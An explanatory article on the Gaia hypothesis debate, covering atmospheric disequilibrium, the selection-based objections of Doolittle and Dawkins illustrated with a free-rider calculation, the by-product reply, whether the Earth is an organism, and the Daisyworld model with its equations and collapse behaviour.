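# The Gaia hypothesis debate and whether ecosystems can be goal-directed wholes

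## What the Gaia hypothesis claims

The Gaia hypothesis is the proposal that life on Earth and its non-living surroundings form a single system that keeps the planet fit for life. The English chemist James Lovelock introduced it in 1972, naming it after the Greek goddess of the Earth, and developed it with the American biologist Lynn Margulis. They used "Gaia" to mean all living things together with the air, water, soil and rock they interact with. Earth scientists now widely accept part of the hypothesis, but evolutionary biologists have resisted the rest since the early 1980s. They credit natural selection with making parts serve the good of a whole, and a planet does not seem to be the kind of thing natural selection can act on.

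### An atmosphere out of equilibrium

Lovelock came to the idea through the search for life on other planets. In 1967 he and Dian Hitchcock argued that the chemical composition of a planet's air could reveal whether anything lived there. Their reasoning rests on chemical equilibrium, the state a mixture reaches when reactions no longer change its composition. Methane lasts only about seven years in the Earth's air because it reacts with oxygen, but microbes that live without oxygen constantly replace it.

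Lovelock and Margulis (1974), in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, calculated that the two gases coexist at levels some 30 powers of ten away from chemical equilibrium. They put the pressure of oxygen in the Earth's air at 210 millibars, compared with 0.3 on a hypothetical lifeless planet midway between Venus and Mars. The gases of the real Venus and Mars, they wrote, are close to equilibrium and resemble what a fire leaves behind. Boyle (2025), in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. If some of the Earth's air and surface rock were sealed in a container for 10,000 years, both would change considerably, while Martian air and rock would stay roughly the same.

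Better measurements have complicated this contrast. Krissansen-Totton, Bergsman and Catling (2015), in *On detecting biospheres from chemical thermodynamic disequilibrium in planetary atmospheres*, calculated how much usable energy each atmosphere would give up if its gases reacted all the way to equilibrium:

Φ = G(observed) − G(equilibrium)

Here G is the Gibbs free energy, which reaches its minimum at equilibrium when temperature and pressure are constant. The result was about 0.06 joules per mole of atmosphere for Venus, 136 for Mars and only 1.5 for the Earth's air alone. Mars's figure is high because sunlight keeps breaking up its carbon dioxide, which leaves carbon monoxide and oxygen together. The Earth stands out only when the calculation includes the ocean, which raises its figure to 2,326. Nearly all of that comes from nitrogen, oxygen and liquid water, which at equilibrium would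 have turned largely into dissolved nitrate. The well-known pairing of oxygen and methane contributes little more than one joule.

The size of the disequilibrium is also an unreliable sign of life. In *When is chemical disequilibrium in Earth-like planetary atmospheres a biosignature*, Wogan and Catling (2019) found that for long stretches of its inhabited history, the Earth was no further from equilibrium than Mars is now. Astronomers still work with Lovelock's idea. *Modern Earth-like Chemical Disequilibrium Biosignatures Are Challenging To Constrain Through Spectroscopic Retrievals* (2025) examines how well telescopes could measure disequilibrium on a distant twin of the Earth.

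The atmosphere's chemical disequilibrium is good evidence that life has remade it. Lovelock and Margulis also concluded that life holds the atmosphere steady and does so for its own good. Disequilibrium is much weaker evidence for the first of these claims and has no bearing on the second.

### The 1974 hypothesis

In their 1974 paper, they proposed that life "acquired control of the planetary environment" soon after it began and has kept it ever since. They wrote that the result is homeostasis "by and for the biosphere". Homeostasis means keeping a variable within a narrow range despite disturbance. Their example was the human body, whose core temperature stays the same whether the surroundings are at 0 or 45 °C. "By" means that living things cause the regulation, and "for" means that they benefit from it. On a strict reading, "for" also means that the regulation exists because it benefits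 them. Most of the later dispute is about the word "for".

The main argument was based on the fact that the Sun brightens as it ages. By the estimates of the time, its output had risen by 30 to 100 per cent since life began. Lovelock and Margulis estimated that under the fainter early Sun, an atmosphere like the present one would have given mean temperatures of −5 or −16 °C, yet the geological record pointed to liquid water throughout. Ammonia from microbes might have warmed the planet as a greenhouse gas. But they argued that an uncontrolled supply would have been precarious, because the evolution of a single vigorous ammonia-eater could have set off irreversible cooling. They concluded that a system must exist that could "sense the trend" and act against it. This is a large step, because many things return to a steady condition without sensing anything. Much of the later work on Gaia is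 about whether the biosphere is one of them.

Lovelock and Margulis wrote about gases as a physiologist writes about organs. They called the atmosphere a "contrivance" and held that, if one assumes the hypothesis, asking what methane is for is as reasonable as asking what fibrinogen, a clotting protein, does in the blood. Methane production uses up to 5 per cent of the energy that photosynthesis captures, so they supposed that it must serve some purpose. They suggested that methane carries hydrogen to the upper atmosphere, where the hydrogen escapes to space and so helps to sustain the oxygen level below. Ammonia, in their account, keeps rain from turning acid. They acknowledged that all this was tentative, writing that they were introducing the hypothesis "at least for entertainment and for the induction of new questions".

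The philosophers Meynell and Lopez, in *Gaia – The Earth is an Organism*, identify three descriptions of Gaia in the paper: the sum of living organisms acting as a single entity, an "active adaptive control system", and a new entity with properties that nobody could predict from the sum of its parts. They point out that the meaning of "adaptive" is unclear. An engineer might call any device adaptive if it adjusts itself to circumstances, but a biologist usually means that natural selection helped shape the trait.

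Lovelock later weakened his claim. In 1974, he and Margulis maintained that conditions over most of the Earth's surface had never departed from those "most favourable for life". In *Geophysiology, the Science of Gaia* (1989), he claimed only that the planet was in a state "tolerable for the biota", meaning living things as a whole.

### Four claims under one name

The name Gaia now covers at least four claims, so people who accept the same evidence can still disagree about Gaia if they have different claims in mind.

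The most modest claim, which no one disputes, is that life affects its environment. Photosynthesis, for example, put the oxygen in the air. A slightly bolder claim is that life and environment evolve together: organisms alter their surroundings, and the altered surroundings change which organisms thrive. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mutual influence of Earth and life can hardly be disputed. But this coevolution has no built-in direction. When free oxygen first built up, it poisoned much of the life that existed, and many microbes survived only in airless mud. It also made oxygen-breathing animals possible.

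The claim that life stabilizes its environment goes further, since it implies that the changes life causes tend, on balance, to damp disturbances in climate and chemistry. Scientists disagree about the evidence for this claim, and one can accept it without supposing that the damping has a purpose. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* (Lenton 2025) reports that the consensus that emerged in reply to early critics was that Gaia must depend mainly on by-products of metabolism, such as the oxygen that plants and algae give off as waste.

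The boldest claim, made in the title of Lovelock and Margulis's 1974 paper, is that life regulates the environment for its own benefit. The evidence for this is disputed, and Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins objected early on that no known evolutionary process could lead organisms to do something because it benefits the whole biosphere.

Researchers disagree about how many of these claims should be called the Gaia hypothesis. The Earth scientist Tyler Volk regards the idea that by-products stabilize the biosphere as a development of the hypothesis, whereas Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, regard it as a rejection. Lenton uses "Gaia phenomenon" for the long-term trend towards better habitability and leaves its cause open. This shifting usage has exasperated critics. Kirchner (2003) complained that there was a great deal of conjecture and that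 people were too reluctant to admit that the data often refute it, though he also thought Gaia was useful as a metaphor and as a source of hypotheses.

Boyle has proposed a falsifiable version of the Gaia hypothesis. He defines it as the claim that the Earth has a continuously maintained chemical disequilibrium that extends over the whole planet, promotes habitability and depends causally on life. The habitability requirement distinguishes the hypothesis from mere coevolution, and the dependence on life distinguishes it from feedbacks that any lifeless planet may have. Boyle also predicts that a similar system will exist wherever else in the universe life has lasted.

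This is the strong version of Gaia, and the arguments should be judged against it. It would be hard to test, given how close to equilibrium the inhabited Earth has sometimes been. It also doesn't imply that anything exists in order to promote habitability, since something can have that effect without existing for that reason. Boyle argues, though, that anyone who holds the strong version must explain how natural selection could have favoured organisms that keep the planet habitable.

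### What needs explaining

Some facts that people cite in favour of Gaia need no special explanation. Hermida and Okasha set aside the contrast with Venus and Mars, at least for the early solar system, because differences in sunlight, size and original atmosphere can account for it. They also set aside stability as such, because any planet that absorbs sunlight and gives off heat will settle into a steady state in which it emits as much energy as it absorbs.

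A bath with the tap running and the plug out behaves the same way. The water rises until it drains as fast as the tap supplies it, and if someone tips in a bucketful, the level soon falls back. That level is an attractor, a state to which a system returns from nearby states. An attractor need not suit anybody, since a frozen state can be as stable an attractor for a planet as a temperate one.

Feedback determines which states are attractors. In negative feedback, a change sets off effects that oppose it, as when a thermostat switches off the heating because a room is too warm. In positive feedback, the effects amplify the change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl. The Earth's climate has both kinds, and both can operate without life. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, so warming leads to more warming. But warmth also speeds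 up the weathering of rock, which draws carbon dioxide out of the air and cools the planet.

Hermida and Okasha think the real puzzle is how the Earth has remained habitable for about four billion years while the Sun grew steadily brighter. Life may not be needed to explain even this. In *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies*, Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026) simulated a lifeless Earth from its core to its atmosphere, defining conditions as habitable if they keep liquid water on the surface. Over 4.5 billion years, the sunlight reaching the simulated planet rose from 943 to 1,370 watts per square metre, or from about 70% of its present strength to 100%. Weathering gradually removed carbon dioxide from the air, and the simulation ended at 286.9 kelvin (just under 14 °C), the Earth's average temperature before industry.

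The final temperature proves little, since the team adjusted the model's clouds to produce it, which left an unrealistically low cloud cover of 8 per cent. But the model also matched most of the 19 measured properties of the Earth they compared it with, including the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. They concluded that life "may not be required" for long-term habitability. If they are right, we can no longer safely infer from the survival of the oceans that life must have been protecting them. Life may still have done much to keep the actual Earth habitable, or it may have made the Earth harder to keep habitable.

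Another objection is that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has stayed habitable long enough to produce them, so they should not be surprised that it has. Boyle agrees, but replies that this does not explain how the Earth came to differ from planets that failed to stay habitable.

Lenton thinks a second property, the intense recycling of the elements that life requires, needs explaining just as much. The Earth receives very little matter from space and loses little besides hydrogen. Volcanoes and the movement of the Earth's plates exchange matter with the interior, but far less than circulates at the surface, where one organism's waste is another's raw material. Animal bodies have nothing like recycling on this scale, and Lenton takes this as a reason not to assume that Gaia needs the same explanation as an organism.

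### Selection, adaptation and by-product

For organisms the explanation is natural selection. Biologists usually state its conditions in a form known as Lewontin's recipe, after the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Doolittle (2025), in *Darwinizing Gaia*, quotes the version of 1970, which has three parts:

1. The individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
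3. Offspring tend to inherit from their parents whatever made the parents more or less successful.

Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic meet all three conditions. Some resist the drug better than others, the resistant ones survive and divide, and their descendants are resistant too. The homeostasis of the human body evolved in the same way. The biosphere, however, appears to have no rivals, parents or offspring.

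Biologists can also use selection to distinguish what a trait is for from what it merely happens to do. An adaptation is a trait that exists, or continues to exist, because selection favoured it for its effect. A by-product is an effect that played no part in the trait's selection. Hermida and Okasha give the example of the bird of paradise's courtship dance, which evolved because it attracts mates, even though it also attracts predators.

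By-products can also be useful, and they can appear far from the organism that causes them. Earthworms burrow for their own ends, but their burrowing aerates the soil, which leads to a greater diversity of plants. This benefit to the plants does not explain why the worms burrow. Defenders of "by and for the biosphere" and their critics disagree about whether the Earth's habitability helps explain what living things do, as attracting mates explains a mating dance, or is only a by-product, as plant diversity is of burrowing.

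If there is only one biosphere and it leaves no descendants, then any regulation it achieves must have arisen without selection of the whole, unlike the regulation of body temperature. How could that happen? And if it did, would the biosphere be goal-directed, so that its goal helps to explain what it does, or only stable, like water in a bath?

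## Why critics said a biosphere cannot be selected

The debate still centers on what two biologists wrote about these questions in the early 1980s. Ford Doolittle reviewed Lovelock's first popular book on Gaia in 1981, and Richard Dawkins discussed it in three pages of *The Extended Phenotype* in 1982.

Doolittle later recalled that the book had "both delighted and infuriated" him. The *New York Review of Books* rejected his essay. Margulis disagreed with it but helped him publish it as "Is Nature Really Motherly?" in *CoEvolution Quarterly* (1981), followed by replies from her and Lovelock. About ten years after the first Gaia paper, Lovelock wrote in *Gaia as seen through the atmosphere* that geochemists had tended to ignore the hypothesis, while Doolittle and Dawkins were prepared to criticise it openly.

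### The argument

Lovelock had not explained how Gaia came about. Doolittle reasoned that, since Lovelock did not believe in a planner, he must mean that natural selection was responsible. Doolittle compared Gaia with a beehive, where selection has shaped the behaviour of individual bees so that together they keep the hive at a steady temperature. If Lovelock was right, selection must also have shaped every organism that affects the climate or the saltiness of the sea. Organisms that help maintain Gaia would then have to leave more offspring than those that do not, and Doolittle could see no reason why they should.

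Unlike the biosphere, a bee colony has offspring. It reproduces when a swarm leaves to found another colony, so a colony that controls its temperature well can have more daughter colonies than one that controls it badly.

Put together, the arguments of Doolittle and Dawkins run as follows:

1. If homeostasis exists because it serves a whole, it is an adaptation of that whole.
2. A whole acquires adaptations only through selection among wholes of its kind.
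3. Selection among wholes requires a population of them that reproduces.
4. There is only one biosphere, and it has no offspring.
5. Selection among the organisms inside the biosphere cannot do the work instead, because it favours cheats over contributors.

It follows that if the Earth does regulate itself, it does not do so because regulation benefits life as a whole.

The second premise is the least controversial of the five, and the other four have all been disputed. Doolittle calls it Williams's Principle, after George Williams, whose 1966 book persuaded most Darwinians to look for explanations at the level of genes. Williams contrasted a herd of fast deer with a fast herd of deer. If each deer runs fast because fast deer escaped predators, the herd will be fast too, but its speed is a by-product, not an adaptation of the herd. The principle is hard to deny given what an adaptation is,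 and Doolittle still accepts it now that he defends Gaia.

### A universe of dead planets

Bodies regulate themselves well because individuals with better regulation passed on more of their genes. Dawkins argued that the biosphere's homeostasis could have evolved this way only if there had been a set of rival Gaias. "The Universe would have to be full of dead planets", he wrote, on which regulation had failed, with a few well-regulated ones such as the Earth dotted among them. He thought this improbable, and added that the successful planets would also have to reproduce by spreading copies of their life to new planets.

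The survival of the best-regulated planets might not be enough to improve regulation further. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 inhabited planets happen to have a crude form of temperature control, and that life on the other 990 eventually dies out. Every living planet now has temperature control, but there are still only ten of them and the control is as crude as before. If life from the ten had spread to the 990 empty planets, there would be a hundred times as many places where an improvement could arise, and that improvement could then spread too. Eyes and kidneys evolved through many such rounds. Boyle reports a similar worry that selection without reproduction may only be able to sort the variants that existed at the start, so that variety can never increase.

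In *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* (2019), Doolittle wrote that he and Dawkins had been wrong about both the lack of a population of biospheres and the need for reproduction. He now thinks that outlasting rivals can count as selection.

Dawkins also considered that Lovelock might avoid this problem by saying that Gaia's adaptations evolved through ordinary selection among organisms on this one planet. He very much doubted that anyone could make such a model work, because it would have "all the notorious difficulties" of group selection, the idea that a trait can spread because it helps a group even though it harms the individuals that have it.

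### Why cheats win

The main difficulty with group selection is cheating. A cheat is any organism that enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it, whether or not it has a mind. Dawkins made fun of what he called the "BBC Theorem", the message he found in television nature programmes that plants, grazers, predators and scavengers all play their parts for the good of the whole. He argued that an organism that uses its own resources to improve its ecosystem will tend to leave fewer offspring than a rival that benefits from the improvement and contributes nothing.

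Meynell and Lopez think the BBC Theorem represents Gaia poorly, because the animals in such programmes hardly affect the planet's chemistry and most of the effect comes from microbes. They are right about the animals, but the argument about cheats applies equally to microbes.

A small calculation shows how it works. Imagine microbes that can make a gas that improves the climate. Without the gas, each microbe leaves 10 offspring. If every microbe makes it, the better climate allows each of them 5 more, and if only some make it, the gain shrinks in proportion. Making the gas uses energy that would otherwise have gone into one more offspring. If *p* is the proportion of microbes that make the gas, then:

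offspring of a contributor = 10 + 5*p* − 1

offspring of a free rider = 10 + 5*p*

A population made up entirely of contributors leaves 14 offspring each, and a population of free riders leaves only 10. Everyone is better off if everyone contributes. But free riders increase in any mixture of the two:

| Proportion of contributors | Offspring of a contributor | Offspring of a free rider | Average |
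|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13.95 | 14.95 | 13.96 |
| 50% | 11.50 | 12.50 | 12.00 |
| 1% | 9.05 | 10.05 | 10.04 |

A free rider always leaves one more offspring than a contributor, because both live in the same climate but only the contributor gives up offspring to improve it. If free riders start as 1 per cent of the population and offspring inherit their parents' type, they become the majority after about 63 generations and make up 99 per cent after about 110. By then they are worse off than the contributors were at the beginning, but selection depends only on how the two types compare within the same generation. A larger benefit would slow the takeover but not prevent it.

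In the example, the climate responds at once. Doolittle pointed out that on the real Earth, the penalty for what he called "irresponsible" behaviour might not arrive for thousands or millions of years. Microbes that divide once a day go through 110 generations in less than four months, so the free riders would replace the contributors long before the climate changed enough to harm any organism.

Cooperation between species does evolve. Dawkins himself, in a comment printed with Margulis's *Gaia Is a Tough Bitch* (1996), praised her for championing the theory that complex cells began as unions of simpler ones. The partners in such a cell largely reproduce together, so one that damages the cell also damages its own prospects. Doolittle described Gaia as a global symbiosis, but its members' survival and reproduction are not tied together in this way on the timescale that matters to selection.

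Biologists have also become more tolerant of group selection since 1982. The Conversation's *Gaia theory* suggests that Dawkins's weak point may be his assumption that selection acts at a single level. Cheats can outcompete contributors within every group while groups of contributors do better than groups of cheats. Boyle explains that which effect is stronger depends on how the population is divided, how closely its members are related and how fast each process runs. Group selection could well protect contributors that live in separate patches of mud, but it cannot protect the makers of a gas that winds carry around the world within a few years, since every organism on Earth then belongs to the same group. *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the early critics regarded Gaia as the ultimate case of group selection, made worse by there being only one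 group.

### Waste costs nothing

The calculation assumes that organisms give something up by contributing. They usually give up nothing to make the gases that matter most to Gaia. Plants, algae and some bacteria split water to get electrons, and the oxygen is left over. A mutant that stopped giving off oxygen would save nothing and would lose this kind of photosynthesis. Similarly, the microbes that make methane live on the energy released by the reaction. They would make it whether or not it served the atmospheric purpose that Lovelock and Margulis looked for.

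Tyler Volk developed this by-product reply, which works well against the charge of cheating. If the fitness penalty in the example falls from 1 to 0, contributors and free riders leave the same number of offspring. If holding back the waste uses energy, contributors leave more. Boyle finds Volk persuasive on the recycling of nutrients in the ocean, where one organism's waste is food for another and neither has to make a sacrifice.

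The reply proves less than it may seem to, because selection can favor microbes whose waste harms the world as easily as microbes whose waste helps it. Suppose that giving off a gas brings a microbe one extra offspring, but the gas is a poison that reduces everyone's offspring by 5 when all the microbes produce it. Each microbe then leaves 10 offspring in a population without the gas and 6 in a population where all produce it. The producers still take over, because in any mixed population they leave one more offspring than the others. The oxygen that poisoned much early life was waste of this kind.

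Boyle therefore objects that there is no clear reason why the by-products of life should, on average, keep a planet habitable any more than the products of chemistry on a lifeless planet should. In 1981 Lovelock answered Doolittle by pointing to how large-scale patterns emerge in the climate, and Margulis by pointing to neglected sources of variation in evolution. Boyle writes that neither addressed Doolittle's main question, whether organisms that help to maintain Gaia leave more offspring. Those who give the by-product reply do address it, by accepting that such organisms may not, but they then need another explanation for the benefit.

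Contributions that take energy can also persist. Some microbes use a great deal of energy to turn nitrogen gas into a form that living things can use, and other plankton end up using much of this nitrogen. The nitrogen-fixers survive because, as Boyle notes, only they can grow where usable nitrogen has run out. As they enrich the water, competitors that don't use this energy crowd them out until nitrogen runs short again. This cycle helps keep the ocean's nitrogen roughly in proportion to its phosphorus. Each microbe's success depends only on the water around it, but the competition still regulates a quantity that matters to the whole ocean.

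The fifth premise is therefore too sweeping. Selection inside the biosphere favours cheats when producing a benefit that everyone shares equally reduces the contributors' fitness. When contributing does not reduce fitness, or the benefits reach the contributor first, selection can maintain the contribution indefinitely. In *Gaia and Natural Selection* (1998), Lenton similarly treated natural selection as an integral part of Gaia and proposed that environmental regulation can emerge at every level "from the individual to the global". The premise is still right that selection among organisms is not directed at keeping the planet habitable, and may work for or against it.

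### Whether the Earth is an organism

Lovelock often compared the Earth to a living thing, and Dawkins complained that he meant it seriously. Lovelock sometimes put it more lightly, as in a later preface to his book, where he wrote that Gaia is "alive in the same way that a gene is selfish". If the Earth is literally an organism, it seems natural to ask how it evolved, and the answer that it could not have evolved looks fatal to the idea.

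Meynell and Lopez reply that the critics have confused Darwinian individuals with organisms. A Darwinian individual is a member of a population that can undergo natural selection. An organism, on the account they take from the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Subrena Smith, is a system whose different parts work together to maintain its structure, using energy and materials from its surroundings. This account depends on self-maintenance rather than reproduction. Dawkins's demands for rival planets, planetary offspring and competition correspond to Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, so in their view he showed only that the Earth is not a Darwinian individual.

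Their main example is a human and their gut microbes. The two depend on each other so closely that many biologists treat them as a single organism, called a holobiont. But people pick up their microbes from many sources besides their parents, so the combination does not pass from parent to child as genes do. The microbe species also differ a good deal from one person to another, while the jobs they do, such as helping with digestion, stay much the same. The holobiont, they argue, is an organism that does not follow Lewontin's recipe.

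This undermines the first premise. Meynell and Lopez distinguish two senses of "function": the effect for which selection favoured a part, and what the part contributes to the working of the system, whatever its history. The nitrogen cycle can have a function in the second sense even if there was never any selection among biospheres. Regulation can therefore serve a whole without being an adaptation of that whole.

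Very little is needed to have a function in the second sense. The plughole of a bath helps keep the water level steady, but this does not mean that the bath is alive or that the level is good for it. Identifying such a function explains how a system works but not why it has the parts it has, which the phrase "for the biosphere" seemed to explain. Meynell and Lopez make the stronger claim that Gaia's traits are adaptations "in the evolutionary sense", insofar as the Earth's surroundings have shaped it to last.

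The holobiont does not help Meynell and Lopez explain how a biosphere could be selected. Even if gut microbes come from many sources, their human hosts have parents, offspring and rivals, and selection has had many generations in which to favour hosts that do well with their microbes. The biosphere has no host on which selection could act in this way. Meynell and Lopez instead use Doolittle's more recent theory that cycles can themselves undergo a form of selection, so this part of their case depends on whether that theory is right.

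Many of Gaia's defenders would rather drop the comparison between the biosphere and an organism. Lenton does so because the biosphere recycles so intensely, and Margulis made the same point when she said that no organism consumes its own waste.

Recycling makes the Earth unlike an animal, but a system that reuses its materials could still be maintaining its own structure, which is what the definition requires. A more serious problem is that Godfrey-Smith and Smith also expect an organism's parts to cooperate a lot and conflict little, and the biosphere is full of predators, parasites and competitors. Meynell and Lopez acknowledge that Gaia may not seem as well integrated as stricter accounts of organisms demand. They answer that plants and fungi are loosely integrated too and that being an organism is a matter of degree.

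On that view, the Earth may well be an organism to some small degree. But calling it one no longer implies that it regulates itself well, which is what made the word interesting. People expect good regulation from organisms because selection has refined their ancestors' regulation, and the Earth had no such ancestors. Lenton's position is safer because it doesn't lead people to expect this of the Earth. Meynell and Lopez leave open whether their distinction is merely a matter of words.

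### What the objection rules out

The objection rules out one explanation of planetary regulation. If biospheres have not competed and reproduced, the Earth's regulation did not evolve as steady body temperature did, through the reproductive success of better-regulated ancestors. Nor did organisms evolve to keep the planet habitable at the expense of their own survival and reproduction.

An argument about the conditions for natural selection cannot settle whether the Earth has been regulated, which is a question for geologists and climate scientists. Doolittle restates the traditional view as holding that stabilizing feedbacks on a global scale are "not impossible", but could only be lucky by-products of processes at lower levels. Kirchner, one of Gaia's most persistent critics, agrees that life and the atmosphere are bound to affect each other and that coupled feedback systems can regulate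 themselves.

Arthur and Wilkinson go further and say that Gaia never needed its own evolutionary explanation. They argue that a theory of the planet must be consistent with natural selection, as it must be with gravity, but need not be derived from natural selection, just as weather forecasters do not use the equations of quantum mechanics. This is a good defence of the claim that life stabilizes its environment, but not of the claim that life does so because stability is good for life. The second claim requires an account of how the benefit could have helped to bring about the regulation, and selection is the only well-understood process by which benefits do this without a designer.

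The objection also removes one reason to expect the biosphere to be well regulated. A long history of selection can explain why a body keeps its temperature steady. Without such a history, a steady planet would be luck, unless interactions between organisms and their surroundings make stability likely. Lovelock and Andrew Watson set out to find such a mechanism with Daisyworld, an imaginary planet on which ordinary competition between black and white daisies is enough to control the temperature.

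## How regulation can arise without selection of the whole: Daisyworld

Lovelock devised Daisyworld as a reply to Doolittle and Dawkins. Watson and Lovelock published the equations in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (1983). They called the model a parable and warned that they were "not trying to model the Earth". They wanted to see what happens when organisms change the temperature and the temperature changes how fast the organisms grow.

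### The model

Daisyworld is a cloudless planet with almost no greenhouse effect, and its sun slowly brightens. Black and white daisies grow on its grey soil. A surface's albedo is the fraction of sunlight it reflects, which is 0.25 for black daisies, 0.5 for bare soil and 0.75 for white daisies.

Both kinds of daisy grow fastest at 22.5 °C and stop growing at 5 and 40 °C. Between those limits, their growth rate β depends on the temperature *T* of the patch where they grow:

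β = 1 − 0.003265 (22.5 − *T*)²

Daisies can spread only onto bare ground. If black daisies cover a fraction *b* of the planet and white daisies a fraction *w*, the bare fraction is *x* = 1 − *b* − *w*, and the two areas change as follows:

rate of change of *b* = *b* (*x* β(black) − 0.3)

rate of change of *w* = *w* (*x* β(white) − 0.3)

The 0.3 is the death rate. Each kind spreads when its growth rate multiplied by the bare fraction is more than 0.3, and shrinks when it is less.

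The daisies affect the temperature through the albedo of the whole planet, *A*, which is the average over all its surfaces:

*A* = 0.5*x* + 0.25*b* + 0.75*w*

The planet warms or cools until it gives off as much energy as it absorbs:

σ (*T*(planet) + 273)⁴ = *SL* (1 − *A*)

The left side is the heat radiated to space, where σ is Stefan's constant. On the right, *S* is 917 watts per square metre and *L* is the sun's brightness, with 1 as the standard value.

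Finally, dark patches are warmer than pale ones:

*T*(patch) = *T*(planet) + 20 (*A* − albedo of the patch)

The number 20 reflects how poorly heat spreads between patches. If heat spread perfectly, the number would be zero and the whole planet would have one temperature.

### Working out the temperature

Suppose both kinds of daisy are present and the area each covers is constant. Then *x* β(black) and *x* β(white) both equal 0.3, so the two growth rates are equal. Because black patches are warmer than white ones and the growth curve is symmetrical, the black patches must be as far above 22.5 °C as the white ones are below it. The last equation gives the difference between their temperatures as 20 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 10 degrees. The black patches are therefore at 27.5 °C and the white patches at 17.5 °C, however bright the sun is.

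The temperature of the planet follows from that of either patch. Using the black one:

*T*(planet) = 27.5 − 20 (*A* − 0.25) = 32.5 − 20*A*

At 5 degrees from the best temperature, the growth rate is 0.918. The bare fraction is then 0.3 ÷ 0.918, or about 0.327, so daisies cover 67.3 per cent of the planet, and only the mixture of colours changes as the sun brightens.

A brighter sun at first warms every patch. Black daisies are then further from their optimum of 22.5 °C and white ones are closer to it, so white daisies spread at the expense of black ones and the planet reflects more light. This continues until the black patches are back at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C. White daisies now cover more of the planet, so its average temperature is lower than it was under the dimmer sun.

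Solving the equations for three levels of brightness shows the size of the effect:

| Brightness *L* | Bare planet | Planet with daisies | Albedo *A* | Black daisies | White daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6 °C | 24.6 °C | 0.394 | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 26.9 °C | 21.8 °C | 0.533 | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 40.9 °C | 20.1 °C | 0.620 | 10% | 58% |

Over this range the bare planet warms by 30 degrees, and the planet with daisies cools by 4.5.

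### The sudden collapse

Lenton and Lovelock (2001) measured the limits of this regulation in *Daisyworld revisited*. They used a sun about 4 per cent stronger, so their values of *L* do not match the table exactly. As the sun brightened, black daisies began to grow at *L* = 0.68 and life lasted until 1.50. The bare planet would have warmed by 60 degrees over that range, but the inhabited one stayed within a band of 11 degrees. Grey daisies that matched the soil, and so had no effect on the temperature, survived only from 0.74 to 1.11.

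Near the upper limit of luminosity, only white daisies are left. Once they cover as much ground as they can, any further brightening of the sun overheats them. As they die, they expose darker soil, which absorbs more sunlight, and the added heat kills more daisies. At *L* = 1.50 this positive feedback wipes them out, and the temperature jumps to that of the bare planet, about 62 °C.

Dimming the sun slightly does not bring the daisies back, because a white seedling on an otherwise bare planet is only about 5 degrees cooler than its surroundings. Lenton and Lovelock found that *L* had to fall to 1.16 before white daisies could grow again. Between 1.16 and 1.50, the planet therefore has two stable states, one with life and one without.

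The planet also becomes more fragile before it collapses. After half the daisies were killed at moderate brightness, the temperature recovered most of the way within two population cycles. Just below *L* = 1.35, this recovery took 11 cycles, and at about 1.35 the remaining daisies died too. The temperature of the undisturbed planet would have given little warning of this.

### Rein control

In their review *Daisyworld* (2008), Wood, Ackland and colleagues describe the model's regulation as rein control, an idea from physiology. A rein can pull but not push, so a rider needs one on each side of the horse. Similarly, a heater can warm a room but not cool it, so it can keep the room at 22.5 °C only while it is colder outside. Black daisies can pull the planet's temperature up and white daisies can pull it down, so together they can oppose a disturbance in either direction.

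The two kinds of daisy also compete for ground, so as one spreads and affects the temperature more, the other shrinks and affects it less. Inman Harvey removed this competition by giving each colour its own bed. His version still regulated the temperature, but it rose slightly as the sun brightened. The competition therefore explains why the original planet overcorrects, but regulation does not depend on it.

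The same arrangement occurs in the body, where insulin lowers blood sugar and glucagon raises it. Boyle notes that the Gaia hypothesis inspired the mathematician Peter Saunders to analyse blood sugar this way. Boyle also describes Daisyworld's regulation as free of error, but this is true only of the patches, because the planet's average temperature drifts from about 26 to 19 °C while both kinds of daisy are present.

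Watson and Lovelock point out that Daisyworld contains no physical reference temperature, unlike a household thermostat, which compares the room with a setting. No daisy responds to the planet's average temperature. Daisies grow best at 22.5 °C, but the planet's average passes through that temperature only when its albedo happens to be 0.5. A steady climate therefore does not require anything to "sense the trend", although Lovelock and Margulis had inferred that it does. Whether Daisyworld's regulation could still count as a goal depends on what a goal requires.

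Each colour of daisy limits its own spread by making its own conditions worse, so the daisies do not stabilize the planet by improving it for themselves, either. When the two colours are in balance, the black daisies are 5 degrees too warm and the white ones 5 degrees too cold. If black daisies spread, they become warmer still and grow more slowly. White daisies also grow more slowly as they spread, because they become even colder.

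Daisyworld helps answer an objection that Kirchner (2003) raised in *The Gaia Hypothesis*. He argued that organisms that improve their surroundings for themselves create positive feedback, so life cannot both stabilize its environment and alter it to its own benefit. Kirchner is right that the two conflict at any one moment, but a system can pass from one to the other, as Daisyworld does. The first black daisies on a cold planet warm themselves and spread rapidly, which is positive feedback. Stability comes later, when more warmth would harm them.

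### Whether the regulation is "baked in"

According to Arthur and Wilkinson, Doolittle objects in *Darwinizing Gaia* that the regulation in Daisyworld is "baked in", meaning that the model's assumptions already contain the result.

Boyle makes the same criticism by comparing Daisyworld with the regulation of blood sugar. Natural selection gave the body one hormone that lowers blood sugar when it is too high and another that raises it when it is too low. In Daisyworld, the modellers built in the matching response themselves by assuming that the daisy that does better in the heat also cools the planet. Wood and colleagues ask why there are no daisies that do well in the cold and make the planet colder. They point out that organisms in nature often push conditions further in the direction that suits them.

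Watson and Lovelock had partly anticipated this. In one test they supposed that warm air rising from black daisies formed white clouds above them, with an albedo of 0.8. Black daisies were still warmer than white ones, but now they too cooled the planet. The white daisies died out because the black ones coped better with the cold, but the black daisies still kept the temperature steady over a wide range of the sun's brightness.

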